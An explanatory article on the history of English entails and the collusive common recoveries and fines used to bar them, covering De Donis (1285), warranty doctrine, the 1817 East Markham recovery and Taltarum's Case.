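# Common recoveries and fines: the collusive lawsuits that broke entailed estates in England

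## What was an entail, and why could its holder not sell the land?

The common recovery and the fine were lawsuits that English landowners brought by agreement, without a real dispute, to change who held a piece of land and on what terms. Landowners used them above all against the entail, a form of grant that kept land in one family by denying each holder the power to sell it. From the 1440s until 1833, a landowner could escape an entail by arranging for a friend or a buyer to sue him for the land and deliberately losing the case. He could then sell or mortgage the land like any other. The statute that forbade the sale stayed in force throughout, and the judges who heard these cases knew their purpose. Some other laws, including current ones that require humans to make certain decisions, also forbid an outcome or reserve a power to certain people. The history of recoveries shows how such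 a rule can lose its effect while its text stays the same.

### One family and its land

English lawyers call a person's right in land an estate, and they classify estates by how long they can last. The fullest is the fee simple, which a grantor creates by giving a manor "to A and his heirs". Despite the wording, the grant gives the heirs no rights of their own, so A can sell the manor immediately. If he keeps it until he dies, it passes under the ordinary rules of inheritance, to a son if there is one and otherwise perhaps to a brother or a cousin.

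A grantor created an entail, or fee tail, by giving a manor "to A and the heirs *of his body*". The last three words meant that only A's descendants could inherit. "Tail" comes from the French *tailler*, to cut, because the grant cut down the class of heirs. A grantor could narrow the class further, to male descendants only or to A's children by a particular wife.

Suppose that A has a son, B, and that the deed also says the manor will go to the grantor's godson, C, if A's descendants ever die out. While A holds the land, he is the tenant in tail. B is the issue in tail, the descendant next entitled to inherit. C has a remainder, the right of a named third party to the land once the entailed line has ended. If the grantor had named nobody, the land would have come back to him or his heirs, and lawyers call that right a reversion. A's line might die out next year or in three centuries. If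 it took that long, a remote heir of C would claim the land.

To bar the entail is to extinguish these waiting claims. A buyer from A needed protection first from B and B's descendants, and then from C.

### What the statute of 1285 ordered

Before 1285 the extra words gave B little protection. The judges read the grant as conditional on A's producing an heir of his body, and they held that he had met the condition once a child was born. Biancalana (2009), in *The growth of the “perpetual” entail*, dates a ruling to this effect to four years before the statute. A could therefore sell the manor in the week of B's birth. The sale cut out B, and it also cut out the grantor, even if B died in infancy and A had no other child. If A did not sell, however, the entail worked as written. Biancalana finds that the reversion or remainder still stood even after a child was born, survived and took possession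 of the land.

Edward I and his parliament supplied it at Easter 1285, in the first chapter of the second Statute of Westminster. Lawyers call the chapter *De Donis Conditionalibus*, "concerning conditional gifts". The official text, *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285*, opens with the grievance of the givers, who thought it "very hard" that holders ignored the terms of their gifts. It describes three such gifts: one to a husband and wife and the heirs of their two bodies, on the express condition that the land would return to the giver if they had none; one "in free marriage", where the same condition applied even though it was unwritten; and one to a single person and the heirs of his body, which is A's case.

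The statute ordered that the will of the donor, as expressed in the charter of gift, "shall henceforth be observed", in the modern translation that the Ames Foundation's *Statutes De Donis and Quia Emptores* reprints. The people who received such a gift had no power to alienate (transfer) the land in a way that kept it from their issue, or from the donor if issue failed. If a wife who held under such a gift outlived her husband and remarried, her second husband had no right in the land after her death, and the children of the second marriage could not inherit it. The statute did not apply to earlier gifts. It also declared void any fine (a recorded court settlement that transferred land) that a holder used on entailed land.

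A could still sign a deed of sale, and the buyer could still move in, but A could no longer give the buyer a title that would outlast A. To enforce the entail, the next person in line had to go to court, and the statute provided a new writ, a written royal order that began a lawsuit, for that purpose. The writ was called formedon, from *forma doni*, "the form of the gift".

If A sells an entailed manor and later dies, his son B can obtain a writ from Chancery, the royal office that issued writs, commanding the buyer to give up the manor. The writ states that the grantor gave the manor to A and the heirs of his body, and that after A's death it ought to descend to B by the form of that gift. B must then prove the gift and his own descent from A. If he succeeds, he takes the land, even if the buyer paid A the full price in good faith.

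B's version of the writ was formedon in the descender. After A's line had died out, the grantor or his heir could claim the land by formedon in the reverter. The drafters of the statute did not set out a form for that writ because, as they noted, Chancery already issued one commonly enough. The statute protects the issue and the grantor but does not mention a third party such as C, though the courts came to allow remaindermen their own writ, formedon in the remainder.

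The remedy was slow. A 1539 letter in the Lisle Letters, the correspondence of Viscount Lisle's household, concerns land in Devon that Sir William Coffyn had held in tail. Coffyn had died without children, so the land should have reverted to John Basset, but Coffyn's nephew claimed it under a transfer from his uncle. The writer warned Lady Lisle that Basset could not simply take possession. He would have to bring an action of formedon, which the writer called "much dilatory", as Basset apparently already knew.

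A 1912 edition of Alexander's *British Statutes* describes several effects that the statute's text does not spell out. Because A could neither sell the land away from his issue nor charge it against them, his creditors could not collect from it after his death. If he committed treason or felony, his family did not lose the land for good, whereas a holder in fee simple forfeited his. According to the same commentary, the statute also turned the donor's mere hope of getting the land back into a true reversion, and made it possible to grant a remainder after an entail. Biancalana's findings make that last claim look too strong, since on his account reversions and remainders after an entail were already valid before 1285 wherever the holder had kept the land.

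### How long the restraint lasted

Biancalana's research has refuted the claim, repeated in many textbooks, that De Donis locked land into families for ever from 1285. This correction changes our understanding of the common recovery, which those textbooks describe as the way out that lawyers found after landowners had put up with entails for most of two centuries.

The statute took the power of sale from "those to whom" the land "is so given". That plainly covers A, but much less plainly B, who inherited the land. The model writ also casts doubt on whether B was covered, since the claimant it describes is a son of the original grantee, suing after his parent's death. The wording did not fit a grandson who wanted to undo a sale by B. But the same sentence of the statute protects the donor where the first grantee had issue who later died without heirs of their own, and it is hard to see how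 that protection could work if B was free to sell. T. F. T. Plucknett, a historian of medieval English law, believed that someone had amended the draft drastically and in haste, starting just after the words about observing the donor's will. A late amendment would explain why such a broad principle has such an awkward rule attached to it, though this remains a conjecture about a lost draft.

Biancalana found that the restraint on selling entailed land expanded in stages, according to Tate's (2005) review of his book, *The Fee Tail and the Common Recovery in Medieval England*. At first some lawyers thought that the statute restrained only the donee, so his heir could sell. By 1292 the courts had extended formedon in the descender to the donee's heir, which put him under the same restraint. Later generations came under it only in the fourteenth century. In the 1420s the restraint became perpetual,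 binding every holder for as long as the line lasted. Common recoveries begin to appear on the plea rolls, the official court records, in the 1440s.

The perpetual entail appeared about 140 years after the statute, and the recovery only about twenty years after that. For much of the earlier period, an entail stopped restraining sale after a number of generations from the original gift, so the present holder might be free to sell. Within a generation of the courts ending this limit, landowners began to use recoveries instead. The closeness of the dates does not prove that one change caused the other, and recoveries may have been in use for some time before historians can recognise them in the rolls. But the dates do show that English land was not tied up in unbreakable entails for the whole period from the reign of Edward I to that of Henry VI.

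Biancalana points out that the statute never fixed how long an entail should last. Judges settled the question over several reigns, and they were as responsible as Parliament for the perpetual entail. Later judges relaxed a rule that earlier judges had made stricter when they let landowners escape entails through a lawsuit.

### Why families made entails, and why holders wanted out

Entails were first used for marriage gifts. A woman's father or another relative would give land to her husband on the wedding, a gift that lawyers called *maritagium*. It was meant to support the couple and their children, and if there were no children her family wanted it back. An entail wrote these terms into the deed. The odd-looking rule in De Donis about second husbands served the same purpose, by keeping land given for the children of one marriage from passing to the children of the next.

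The other main use of an entail was to control who held the land in later generations. A landowner who left his manor to his son in fee simple had to trust the son, and then the next holder, though either might not deserve it. With an entail, he could decide who would hold the land after his son and after his grandson, and neither could gamble it away. Because entailed land was immune from debts and forfeiture, the family was also protected against a holder's bad luck and political mistakes, as well as his extravagance.

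This control left living fathers with less power over their heirs. If A held in fee simple, he could threaten to leave the manor to someone else, so B had reason to behave. Under an entail, B would get the land whatever A thought of him. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s were for generations the standard account of English law, put disobedient children first in his list of the mischiefs that entails had caused. He also listed farmers who lost their leases when the landlord who had granted them died, unpaid creditors, and buyers who lost land they had fairly bought because of an entail they had not been told about. The list is a one-sided argument against entails, written long after the event by a lawyer who approved of recoveries. But the grievances in it follow directly from how the entail worked.

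Debt was often the holder's pressing problem. A could pledge the manor to a lender, but the pledge was worth only as much as A's own interest, which ended when he died and B took the land free of the loan. A prudent lender would therefore advance little. A could not raise money by selling a field either, because its buyer ran the same risk as a buyer of the whole manor.

A holder might also want to keep the land in the family but change the terms on which it descended. The grantor had fixed those terms without knowing who would be alive fifty years later. By then the holder might have daughters to provide for, or a marriage to arrange with a family that insisted on its own terms. Archivists at the University of Nottingham, explaining the deeds that recoveries left behind, note that land freed from its old entail could be sold, mortgaged, or settled again with a new one. Some holders who went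 to court to end one entail already had another ready to replace it.

Doubtful titles were a further reason, even for a person who thought his land was not entailed. Medieval England had no general register of land. A deed from a great-grandfather's time might be lying in a cousin's chest, and if it contained the words "heirs of his body" the cousin might have a claim. The change of the 1420s must have made this worse. Old entails had mostly been harmless because the restraint ran out after a few generations, but once it became perpetual, an entail's age no longer reassured a buyer. Buyers therefore had good reason to want a procedure that would destroy any old entail, known or unknown.

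### Warranty, and two earlier ways to defeat the heir

Before the recovery, landowners had some means of escaping an entail, which came from the law of warranty. When A sold land, he normally promised, for himself and his heirs, to warrant it to the buyer. If a third person sued for the land, the buyer could call A into court to defend the title, which was called vouching to warranty. If the defence failed, A had to give the buyer other land of the same value. When A died, this duty passed to his heir.

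An inherited warranty also protected the buyer from the seller's heir. Suppose that A sells land with a warranty and dies, and his heir, B, then claims the land from the buyer. B has inherited A's duty to defend the buyer's title against all claimants, including B himself. Under the common law, a person who had to warrant a title could not attack it. If this rule had applied without limit to entails, it would have defeated De Donis at once, because every tenant in tail would have sold with a warranty and every heir would have lost his claim.

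The judges avoided this by asking who had given the warranty. Francis Stoughton Sullivan, who taught law in Dublin in the eighteenth century, explains the distinction in *Lecture XVII*. A warranty by the tenant in tail himself was "lineal", and it did not bar his issue unless they had inherited assets from him, meaning other land in fee simple equal in value to the land he had sold.

Suppose the entailed manor brings in £20 a year, and A sells it with warranty. If A dies leaving his son B another estate worth £20 a year in fee simple, B cannot recover the manor, because he has received its equivalent and must honour his father's warranty. If A dies leaving nothing, B brings his formedon and wins. The rule rested on the idea that an heir who has land of equal value in exchange has suffered no loss worth a lawsuit, and the lawyers who built the common recovery relied on the same idea.

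This was poor security for the buyer. The buyer's title depended on what A would own when he died, which might be decades away. A man who sells family land is often short of money, and nothing obliged A to keep his fee simple land until his death. Even if enough land did descend, the warranty barred B because he was A's heir, but C, who was not related to A, had inherited no warranty from him and could still claim if A's line failed.

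A warranty from someone outside the entail, which Sullivan calls "collateral", barred the heir even if he inherited no assets from the person who gave it. Sullivan's example, adapted to the family above, adds A's brother D, who has no interest in the entailed land. D joins in A's sale and adds his own warranty, releases the land to the buyer with warranty afterwards, or turns A out and sells the land himself with warranty. D then dies childless, and B is his heir. B inherits D's promise to defend the buyer, so he can no longer sue for the manor, although D has left him nothing.

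Sullivan concedes that this construction may seem surprising at first, and it is hard to see much justice in it. B loses his inheritance through the promise of an uncle who had no right to the land and gave him nothing for it. The construction can be defended only on the narrow ground that De Donis restrained the people who received the gift. D had received nothing, so the statute did not affect his warranty, which kept the force it had always had at common law.

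The collateral warranty was a stronger conveyancing device than assets by descent, but it was harder to arrange. The family needed an uncle who was willing to help disinherit his nephew. He also had to die without children, because a child would be his heir and inherit the warranty, leaving B free of it. A buyer could only judge the odds of this when he paid.

With either device, the buyer had to wait for a death to learn whether he owned the land. He wanted a title that was safe against both B and C from the day of the sale. The common recovery gave him one by making the warranty, and the promise of land of equal value, part of the lawsuit.

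## How did a common recovery work?

A common recovery relied on the rule that a warrantor who failed to defend a title had to replace the lost land. In a genuine dispute the defendant received substitute land, but in a common recovery the parties chose a warrantor who owned none.

Blackstone's chapter *Of Alienation by Matter of Record* explains the suit through an invented sale. David Edwards holds land in tail and wants to sell it to Francis Golding in fee simple. Golding sues him for it. Edwards answers that Jacob Morland warranted the title when the land was originally purchased, and asks the court to call Morland in. Morland appears and takes over the defence, but fails to return after a break for private discussion. The judges give the land to Golding. They also give Edwards a right to land of equal value from Morland, who is usually the court crier and has no land to give.

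Lawyers called this a recovery with single voucher, because the defendant vouched (called in) only one warrantor. By the 1760s they normally used at least two. In a recovery with double voucher, the landowner first conveyed the land to a friend. The claimant sued the friend, the friend vouched the landowner, and the landowner vouched the crier.

The University of Nottingham holds the official copy of an 1817 double-voucher recovery of land at East Markham and Tuxford in Nottinghamshire, and its archivists have transcribed the whole text. Our Warwickshire's *Common Recovery, Keresley* describes another, now in the county record office at Warwick. Both involve the same roles as Blackstone's double-voucher example, in which Edwards becomes the friend and John Barker holds the entail.

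| Part in the suit | Blackstone's example | East Markham and Tuxford, 1817 | Keresley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demandant (the claimant) | Francis Golding | Thomas Ward Denison | William Lewton Clarke |
| Tenant to the praecipe (the defendant) | David Edwards | James Hall | Charles Thelwell Abbott |
| First vouchee (the landowner) | John Barker | Sir Thomas Woollaston White | Martin, Jane and Elizabeth Holbeche |
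| Common vouchee (the last warrantor) | Jacob Morland | George Humphrys | Charles Browning |
| Supposed wrongdoer | Hugh Hunt | Hugh Hunt | Hugh Hunt |

### The deed that made a defendant

Sir Thomas Woollaston White, a baronet, was the tenant in tail of the Nottinghamshire land. On 8 April 1817 he conveyed it to James Hall, making Hall the tenant to the praecipe, the person against whom the claimant would obtain his writ. (*Praecipe*, "command", was the first word of the writ in its earlier Latin form.) Landowners usually chose a lawyer, an agent or some other associate for this role.

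This transfer was real, because a claimant could recover a freehold only from the person who held it. If the defendant did not hold it, the whole recovery was void. Blackstone remarks that although these suits were "fabulous and fictitious", the actors in them still had to be properly qualified. A tenant in tail could meet this requirement because he could always pass a title good for his own lifetime. Such a title was worth little to a buyer, but Hall needed to hold the land for only a few weeks.

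Conveyancers still made mistakes at this step. For example, if someone else held the freehold under a long-standing lease for life, the landlord's deed gave the intended defendant nothing that a claimant could recover. Parliament passed an Act in George II's reign to save recoveries with such faults. It allowed the person entitled to the next freehold after such a lease to make the tenant to the praecipe. It also saved recoveries in which the parties had signed the deed after the judgment, provided that both fell in the same law term. After twenty years in possession, a buyer could use the deed as sufficient proof of the recovery, even if the clerks had never properly entered the judgment on the roll.

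### Hugh Hunt and the missing entail

The suit took place in the Court of Common Pleas at Westminster, which had exclusive jurisdiction over actions for freehold land, according to Joshua Williams's nineteenth-century textbook *Principles of the Law of Real Property*. Thomas Ward Denison claimed that he had owned the Nottinghamshire property under the king then reigning. He alleged that Hugh Hunt had turned him out "unjustly and without Judgment" within the past thirty years, and that Hall had come into the land only after that.

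None of this was true. Denison had not lost the land to anyone, and Hugh Hunt did not exist. Hunt was also named as the man who had dispossessed Golding in Blackstone's example, half a century earlier, and Clarke at Keresley. Our Warwickshire says that his name appears in no other type of legal document, so a reader can identify a common recovery by it.

Denison needed Hunt because this form of writ required a past wrong. He could not say that Hall had wrongfully taken the land from him, since Hall had just received it openly from White. By alleging that Hall had entered after Hunt's wrong, Denison avoided having to explain how the land had passed from Hunt to Hall. Because Hunt was invented, the accusation damaged no real person's reputation, and he could not come to court to deny it.

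Denison's description of the property was nearly as artificial. He claimed twenty houses, ten gardens, some rights of common, and 405 acres each of "land" (which here meant arable), meadow and pasture. The figure was probably repeated as a precaution, so that no field fell outside the judgment because someone had ploughed it or turned it over to grass. The University of Nottingham warns researchers that such descriptions give only a vague idea of the property.

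The enrolled record of 1817 does not mention the entail, the original gift or the heirs of anyone's body, and White appears in it only as a man who had warranted a title. The parties therefore asked the judges to decide a claim about an intruder and a broken warranty, without raising the question of whether a tenant in tail could sell his land, which De Donis plainly forbade.

### Two warranties, one of them false

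Hall came to court, denied Denison's claim in the usual words and vouched White to warranty. The judges told White to appear on 16 May 1817, the day after Ascension Day. He sent an attorney, John Brownley, who accepted the duty to warrant. This part of the case had some truth in it, because Hall had received the land from White.

A warrantor who accepted the duty took the defendant's place. Denison therefore repeated his claim against White, whom the clerk now described as "Tenant by his own warranty". White in turn vouched George Humphrys, who was already in the courtroom and accepted at once. This warranty was false, because White had not bought his family's land from Humphrys and Humphrys had never promised him anything about it. Lawyers called Humphrys the common vouchee because he served as the last warrantor in one recovery after another.

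The archivists at Nottingham report that the crier sometimes played the common vouchee under a fictitious name, such as Moses Mills, Thomas Cut or Ralph May. Our Warwickshire regards Charles Browning, the last warrantor at Keresley, as imaginary too. A man still came forward to answer to the name, because the procedure required the common vouchee to appear in person.

Denison then made the same claim a third time, against Humphrys, who correctly answered that Hugh Hunt had never dispossessed Denison. Humphrys "putteth himself upon the Country", meaning that he asked for a jury to decide the question. An honest jury would have had to agree with him, so the parties had to end the case before a jury could hear it.

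### The private talk and the default

Denison asked the court for leave to imparl, or confer in private with his opponent. In a genuine suit this gave the two sides a chance to settle, and the judges routinely granted it. Denison and Humphrys left together, and Denison came back alone. An officer called for Humphrys, who did not answer, and the clerk recorded that he had "departed in contempt of the Court".

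The parties needed this default because a side that failed to appear lost without a trial. Nobody therefore had to give evidence about Hunt or lie on oath to a jury, and Humphrys's denial stayed on the roll untested.

Everyone who took part knew what was happening. Hall and White had arranged the suit with Denison beforehand, and the deeds behind it stated its purpose. The judges had watched a landless man, often an employee of their own court, accept the same duty and walk out in case after case. The public could also find out, since Blackstone called the suit a "collusive recovery" in a book for students, and the 1797 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* reprinted his explanation almost word for word in its article *Recovery*. White's issue and the holders of any remainder, who stood to lose the land, were the most likely to be unaware. They were not parties to the suit, and none of its steps involved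 telling them about it.

### The judgments

On the default, the court awarded Denison possession of the land against Hall, which was the result the parties wanted. It also awarded compensation under the chain of warranties, with Hall to receive land of equal value from White, and White to receive land of equal value from Humphrys.

White, unlike Humphrys, may well have owned other land, so in theory he had exposed himself to a serious claim. He relied on Hall not to enforce it. Hall had accepted the land only so that Denison could sue him for it, and the Nottingham archivists state that nobody expected these transfers of compensation to happen. White may have had a further safeguard. The names "Hall Ross and Brownley" at the foot of the official copy look like those of a firm of attorneys. If they are, Hall was probably a partner of the attorney who appeared for White.

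At Denison's request, the court then ordered the sheriff of Nottinghamshire to put him in possession. The sheriff, Thomas Blackborne, reported that he had done so on 22 May. His report follows a set form and is weak evidence that anyone went to East Markham. According to the documents, the process took a little over six weeks from the date of White's deed.

A landowner could not always move so quickly, because the court heard recoveries only during the law terms. Blackstone notes that nearly five months could pass between one term and the next. If a tenant in tail died while waiting to "suffer" a recovery, as lawyers called going through one, his heir took the land under the entail.

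### Who held the land afterwards

Denison now had the land in fee simple, but he would not keep it. The deed that made Hall the defendant also stated that, once Denison had won, the land was to belong to Henry Gally Knight and Francis Ferrand Foljambe, trustees with instructions to sell it. The Duke of Newcastle eventually bought it.

Lawyers called this part of the arrangement declaring the "uses" of the recovery. A person who held land "to the use of" someone else was its owner only in name, and the Statute of Uses, passed under Henry VIII, automatically turned the other person's interest into legal ownership. The demandant, whom Blackstone calls "a mere instrument or conduit-pipe", therefore took the fee simple and passed it on in the same instant.

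Lawyers said that a deed signed before the recovery led the uses and that one signed afterwards declared them. Deeds signed after the recovery came under some doubt when the Statute of Frauds of 1677 required trusts to be in writing, but an Act of Queen Anne's reign confirmed that they were valid. If nobody had paid for the land and no deed stated the uses, the benefit went back to the landowner who had suffered the recovery, and he now held the land in fee simple.

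This makes a recovery hard to interpret without the deeds that went with it. Anyone who read only the recovery of 1817 would conclude that White was conveying his land to Denison, when Denison merely passed it on. Our Warwickshire concludes that the Holbeches held the Keresley land and were conveying it to Clarke, the demandant. That is the natural reading and may be right, but Clarke may also have merely passed the land on.

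Many landowners went through a recovery to set up a new entail. Blackstone's appendix gives an example in a full set of papers for the Barker family, including the recovery's writ and roll, which St George Tucker kept in his American edition, *Blackstone's Commentaries* (1803). Abraham and Cecilia Barker hold the land only for their lives. John Barker, who is about to marry, has a remainder in tail, so the land will pass to him and his descendants when they die. All three join in making the tenant to the praecipe, since Abraham and Cecilia have the present freehold and John has the entail. The tenant then vouches John, John vouches Morland, and the recovery destroys John's entail and the remainders that followed it.

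The deed then divides ownership of the land again. After the marriage John will hold it for his life only. If his wife survives him, she will hold it for her life. It will then pass in tail to their first son, with their other sons and then their daughters next in line. John gives up an entail that he could have broken for his own benefit, and the new entail goes to a child who is not yet born.

### What happened to a farm worth £100 a year

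Suppose A holds an entailed farm that yields £100 a year. His son B is next in line, and C has the remainder. A wants to sell the farm.

Without a recovery, A can give a buyer the farm only for A's lifetime. If everyone expects A to live another fifteen years, the buyer can expect at most £1,500 in rent, and he will pay less than that because he has to wait for the money and A might die sooner. If A could sell the fee simple, the buyer might pay twenty-five times the annual rent, or £2,500.

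A therefore suffers a recovery. The buyer, or someone acting for him, is the demandant and wins the farm. The court orders the crier to give A land worth £100 a year. The crier has no land, so A gets nothing from him, but the buyer has paid A £2,500.

B used to expect a farm worth £100 a year when his father, A, died. He now stands to inherit A's claim against the crier for land of the same value, and C's prospects depend on the same claim. At least £1,000 of the buyer's money paid for the years after A's death, which had belonged to B and C under the entail. A can spend that money or leave it to whomever he likes.

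### Why the recompense was said to bind B

The court ordered the crier to provide land, which lawyers called the recompense, and they used it to explain why B could not get the farm back. Judges had debated the point as early as 1472. By Blackstone's time, the argument started from the rule that land awarded to replace entailed land took on the same entail. If A ever obtained a £100 farm from the crier, he would hold it in tail, and B would inherit it when A died, just as he would have inherited the original. B would then have lost one farm and gained another of the same value, so he could hardly complain that his father had disinherited him, or ask for both farms.

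This argument is good if the warrantor is honest. Suppose A's grandfather had received the farm from a rich neighbour who warranted the title, and a stranger then sued A and won because the neighbour did not defend the title. The neighbour has land and must give A another farm worth £100 a year. That farm is entailed too, so B inherits it and the purpose of De Donis is met.

The older rule on lineal warranties rested on the same idea, but it barred the son only if he had actually inherited land of equal value. In a recovery, the award of such land was enough, even if no one ever received it. B lost the farm because he had a right to equivalent land from a man whom the parties had chosen because he could not provide it.

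Blackstone admits that getting land from the common vouchee, though possible "in contemplation of law", is very improbable. Even if the crier inherited an estate, he would have made the same promise in every other recovery in which he served. After 300 recoveries of farms like A's, he would owe land worth £30,000 a year, and B would be one of 300 claimants.

The argument also depends on a warranty that the crier never gave. If he had truthfully said, when A vouched him, that he had never sold or guaranteed the farm to anyone, there would have been no award against him. The recompense was therefore a reason to bind B only if the court accepted that the warranty was real and that a very unlikely event would happen later. The argument worked because nobody in court had any interest in challenging either assumption.

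### Why the argument fitted C badly

C was harder to deal with. B is A's heir under the entail, so he would naturally take whatever A takes in place of the farm. C is not A's heir and may not be related to him. The crier supposedly made his promise to A, and C had no part in it.

The usual answer was that the substitute farm would pass in the order set by the original grant, first to A and his descendants and then, when they died out, to C. Blackstone accepts this for most holders of remainders and reversions but concedes that "it will not always hold". He cites Pigott, who wrote a treatise on recoveries, for the view that the judges had been cunning in inventing other reasons to keep recoveries valid.

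One of those other reasons was that the recovery moved the entail from A to the buyer rather than destroying it. The law then treated the entail as lasting for ever in the hands of the buyer, his heirs and anyone to whom they sold. C's remainder was to begin when the entail ended, so it would never begin.

On the £100 farm, this means that if B dies childless and A has no living descendants, C still cannot claim. C was entitled to the farm when A's descendants died out, but the law treats the entail as continuing in a buyer who is not related to A. Since the entail can pass to strangers and outlast the family, it is in effect a fee simple.

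The two explanations are also inconsistent with each other. Lawyers could tell B that he had been compensated for his father's loss of the entailed farm, and tell C that the entail on that farm still existed and always would. But if the entail still existed, it is hard to see why B should not inherit under it.

Blackstone thought the aim of breaking entails laudable but complained of "such awkward shifts, such subtle refinements, and such strange reasoning". He reported that the courts of his day had stopped worrying about the theory and regarded a recovery simply as the formal way for a tenant in tail to convey his land. Williams later described the proceedings as "solemn juggling" that could not have lasted long without substantially benefiting the community. Both writers defended recoveries by their results, and neither claimed that the crier's fictitious land had protected anyone.

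### Why the landowner had himself vouched

Lawyers no longer used the theory to justify recoveries, but it still determined which kind a careful buyer would insist on. According to Blackstone, a recovery with a single voucher, in which the claimant sued the tenant in tail directly, barred only the estate the tenant held at that moment. If the claimant sued someone else, who then vouched the tenant in tail, the judgment barred "every latent right and interest" the tenant might have in the land.

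The difference follows from what the recompense was supposed to replace. A defendant who lost land in court lost the interest by which he was holding it, and the substitute land replaced only that interest. A warrantor, who was no longer holding the land, answered for the title with whatever rights to it he had from any source, so the substitute land replaced all of them.

Suppose A inherited the £100 farm under an entail that his great-grandfather made. Some years ago he conveyed the farm to a friend, who granted it back to him under a new entail with different terms, so A now holds under the new entail. If the buyer uses a single voucher, the recovery bars only the new entail. When A dies, B can produce the great-grandfather's deed, bring an action of formedon and take the farm from a buyer who paid £2,500 for it.

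With a double voucher, A first conveys the farm to a tenant to the praecipe, who vouches him. A then answers for the title under the old entail, the new one, and any other deed that might have given him a right to the farm, so the buyer does not need to know how many such deeds exist or what they contain. England had no general register of land, so this protection was worth the cost of an extra deed and an extra defendant.

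The protection covered only rights that A himself had. If the great-grandfather's entail had passed to an elder branch of the family, and A's branch had been in possession by mistake, A had no right under that entail to lose, so a cousin from the elder branch could still sue the buyer, no matter how many warrantors had come to court.

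## Where did the common recovery come from, and what did Taltarum's Case decide?

The double voucher protected buyers against a danger that came up in Taltarum's Case, a Cornish land dispute argued in the Common Pleas in 1472. The court's rolls show that landowners had already been using recoveries for about thirty years, though lawyers believed for centuries that the common recovery began with this case. The judges debated how far a recovery reached and who could serve as the warrantor.

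### Recoveries in the court rolls

Biancalana (2001, *The Fee Tail and the Common Recovery in Medieval England*) searched the Common Pleas rolls and found a possible first attempt at a common recovery in 1436 and the first recovery in 1440. His counts rise after that.

| Date | Recoveries on the rolls |
|---|---|
| 1440s | A handful in most years |
| 1450s | About a dozen a year |
| 1472 | 70 |
| 1502 | 240 |

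The earliest dates are the least certain, because the clerks enrolled a collusive suit in the same form as a genuine one. A warrantor who failed to come back to court in 1436 may have been colluding, or he may have given up a bad case. A historian can be more confident when the same pattern recurs many times a year, or when a surviving deed shows that the two sides had already agreed on a sale. For this reason Biancalana not only counted recoveries but also catalogued more than three hundred of them with the transactions behind them. These are a small share of the total, since the yearly figures imply something like five thousand recoveries between 1440 and 1502.

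Taltarum's Case cannot have started the rise in recoveries, because the yearly number was already climbing steeply before the judges heard the argument. It grew almost sixfold between the mid-1450s and 1472, then took thirty years to grow by a factor of three and a half. Landowners did bring far more recoveries in the decade after 1472 than in the decade before, and talk of the case among lawyers may have encouraged some of them.

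### A judgment that the heir could not undo

Landowners tried to defeat entails with arranged lawsuits before the 1440s. In the simplest version, A, the tenant in tail, agrees to sell his manor, and the buyer sues him for it on an invented claim. A doesn't appear in court, so the judges award the manor to the buyer by default. The buyer now has a judgment as well as a deed.

This did not make the buyer safe. When A died, his son B could bring a formedon, the action that enforced an entail, and the buyer would produce the judgment in reply. B could then attack the judgment by arguing that his father had lost only because he failed to defend the land, and that the buyer had never had any right to it. Lawyers called this "falsifying" the recovery. If B succeeded, the judgment protected the buyer no better than the deed.

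An heir could undo a judgment that the tenant in tail had lost by his own default, but not one that a warrantor had lost. Biancalana identifies this difference as the opening lawyers used. The distinction makes sense if the suit is honest. When a warrantor fails to appear, B cannot complain that his father, A, neglected the case, because A came to court and did everything the law required. The warrantor is at fault and has to make up the loss with other land.

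The lawyers' only new step was to arrange the warrantor's failure in advance. Every other part of the suit, including the vouching, the private talk and the order for land of equal value, was already in daily use. A lawyer in 1440 could therefore put together a recovery without asking the judges to accept a new rule, which may be why nobody has found a case in which judges first approved a recovery.

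The early suits were simpler than the recovery of 1817. They usually had a single voucher and no intruder like Hugh Hunt. The buyer sued by a writ of right, which was used to decide which side had the better title, so he did not need an intruder to explain how he had lost the land.

### The Smith family's land at Portreath

Taltarum's Case concerned a house and 100 acres at Portreath in Cornwall. Thomas Trevistarn had granted the property to William Smith in tail. When William died, his eldest son, Humphrey, inherited it under the entail.

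Humphrey then conveyed 24 of the acres to John Tregoz, who granted them back to Humphrey and his wife, Jane, under a new entail, with a remainder to Humphrey's heirs. This was probably a marriage settlement, since Trevistarn's original grant was to William and his descendants and did not include Jane.

As a result, two entails applied to the same 24 acres. Under Trevistarn's, the land belonged to William's descendants, who included Humphrey's younger brother, Robert, and Robert's son, John. Tregoz's entail was for the descendants of Humphrey and Jane. Humphrey held the land under the newer grant, but the older one still existed. It would matter again if Humphrey and Jane had no children, and Jane did die childless.

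In the Easter term of 1465 Thomas Talcarn brought a writ of right against Humphrey. Humphrey vouched Robert Kyng, and Talcarn won judgment. Humphrey probably believed that this had got rid of both entails, since people expected a recovery to do so.

Talcarn seems to have done nothing with his judgment for years. F. W. Maitland, the historian who found the case on the plea roll, concluded that Humphrey stayed on the land until he died, that it then passed to Robert and after him to John, and that only then did Talcarn enter and convey it to Henry Hunt. A later reconstruction puts the transfer to Hunt before Humphrey's death and suggests that Talcarn never had possession. On either account, John put Hunt off the land. Hunt claimed it through the recovery of 1465, and John claimed it through his grandfather's entail.

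Hunt sued John Smith under a statute of Richard II's reign against forcible entry, so the case would now be called *Hunt v Smith*. Talcarn was not a party, but the case took his name because of his earlier recovery. The printed reports misspelt the name as "Taltarum". The clerks who wrote the plea roll always used a *c* or a *k* in place of the second *t*.

The two sides pleaded in turn:

- John relied on Trevistarn's grant. He was now William's heir under it, so he said that he had a right to enter.
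- Hunt answered that Talcarn's recovery against Humphrey had destroyed that entail.
- John replied that Humphrey had held the 24 acres under Tregoz's grant when Talcarn sued him. The recovery might have destroyed that entail, but it had not touched Trevistarn's.

A separate answer for the house and the other 76 acres was that Humphrey had not held the freehold of them in 1465. If that was true, the recovery of that part was void because it had no proper defendant.

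John's point about the 24 acres was good even if the court took the promise of substitute land seriously. Any land from Kyng would replace only Humphrey's interest under Tregoz's grant, so it would go to the children of Humphrey and Jane, and John was not one of them. He would lose the Portreath land under the older entail and have no claim, even in theory, to anything in its place.

### Two judges against two

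Four judges discussed the case: Chief Justice Thomas Bryan, Richard Nele, Richard Choke and Thomas Littleton, whose book on tenures became the standard introduction to English land law. They considered which entail a recovery barred and who the warrantor had to be, and split evenly on the second question. Bryan and Nele thought that a recovery bound the heir only if the tenant had vouched the original donor or the donor's heir. Choke and Littleton would accept a stranger as warrantor.

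In Bryan and Nele's view, the warranty remains connected with the entail. A donor who gave land in tail could owe the family a duty to defend their title, and that duty passed to his heir. If the donor or his heir failed to defend the title and had to provide other land, that land clearly took the place of the original gift. A stranger had given the family nothing, so it is harder to explain why land he owed A should descend to B on terms that someone else had written long before.

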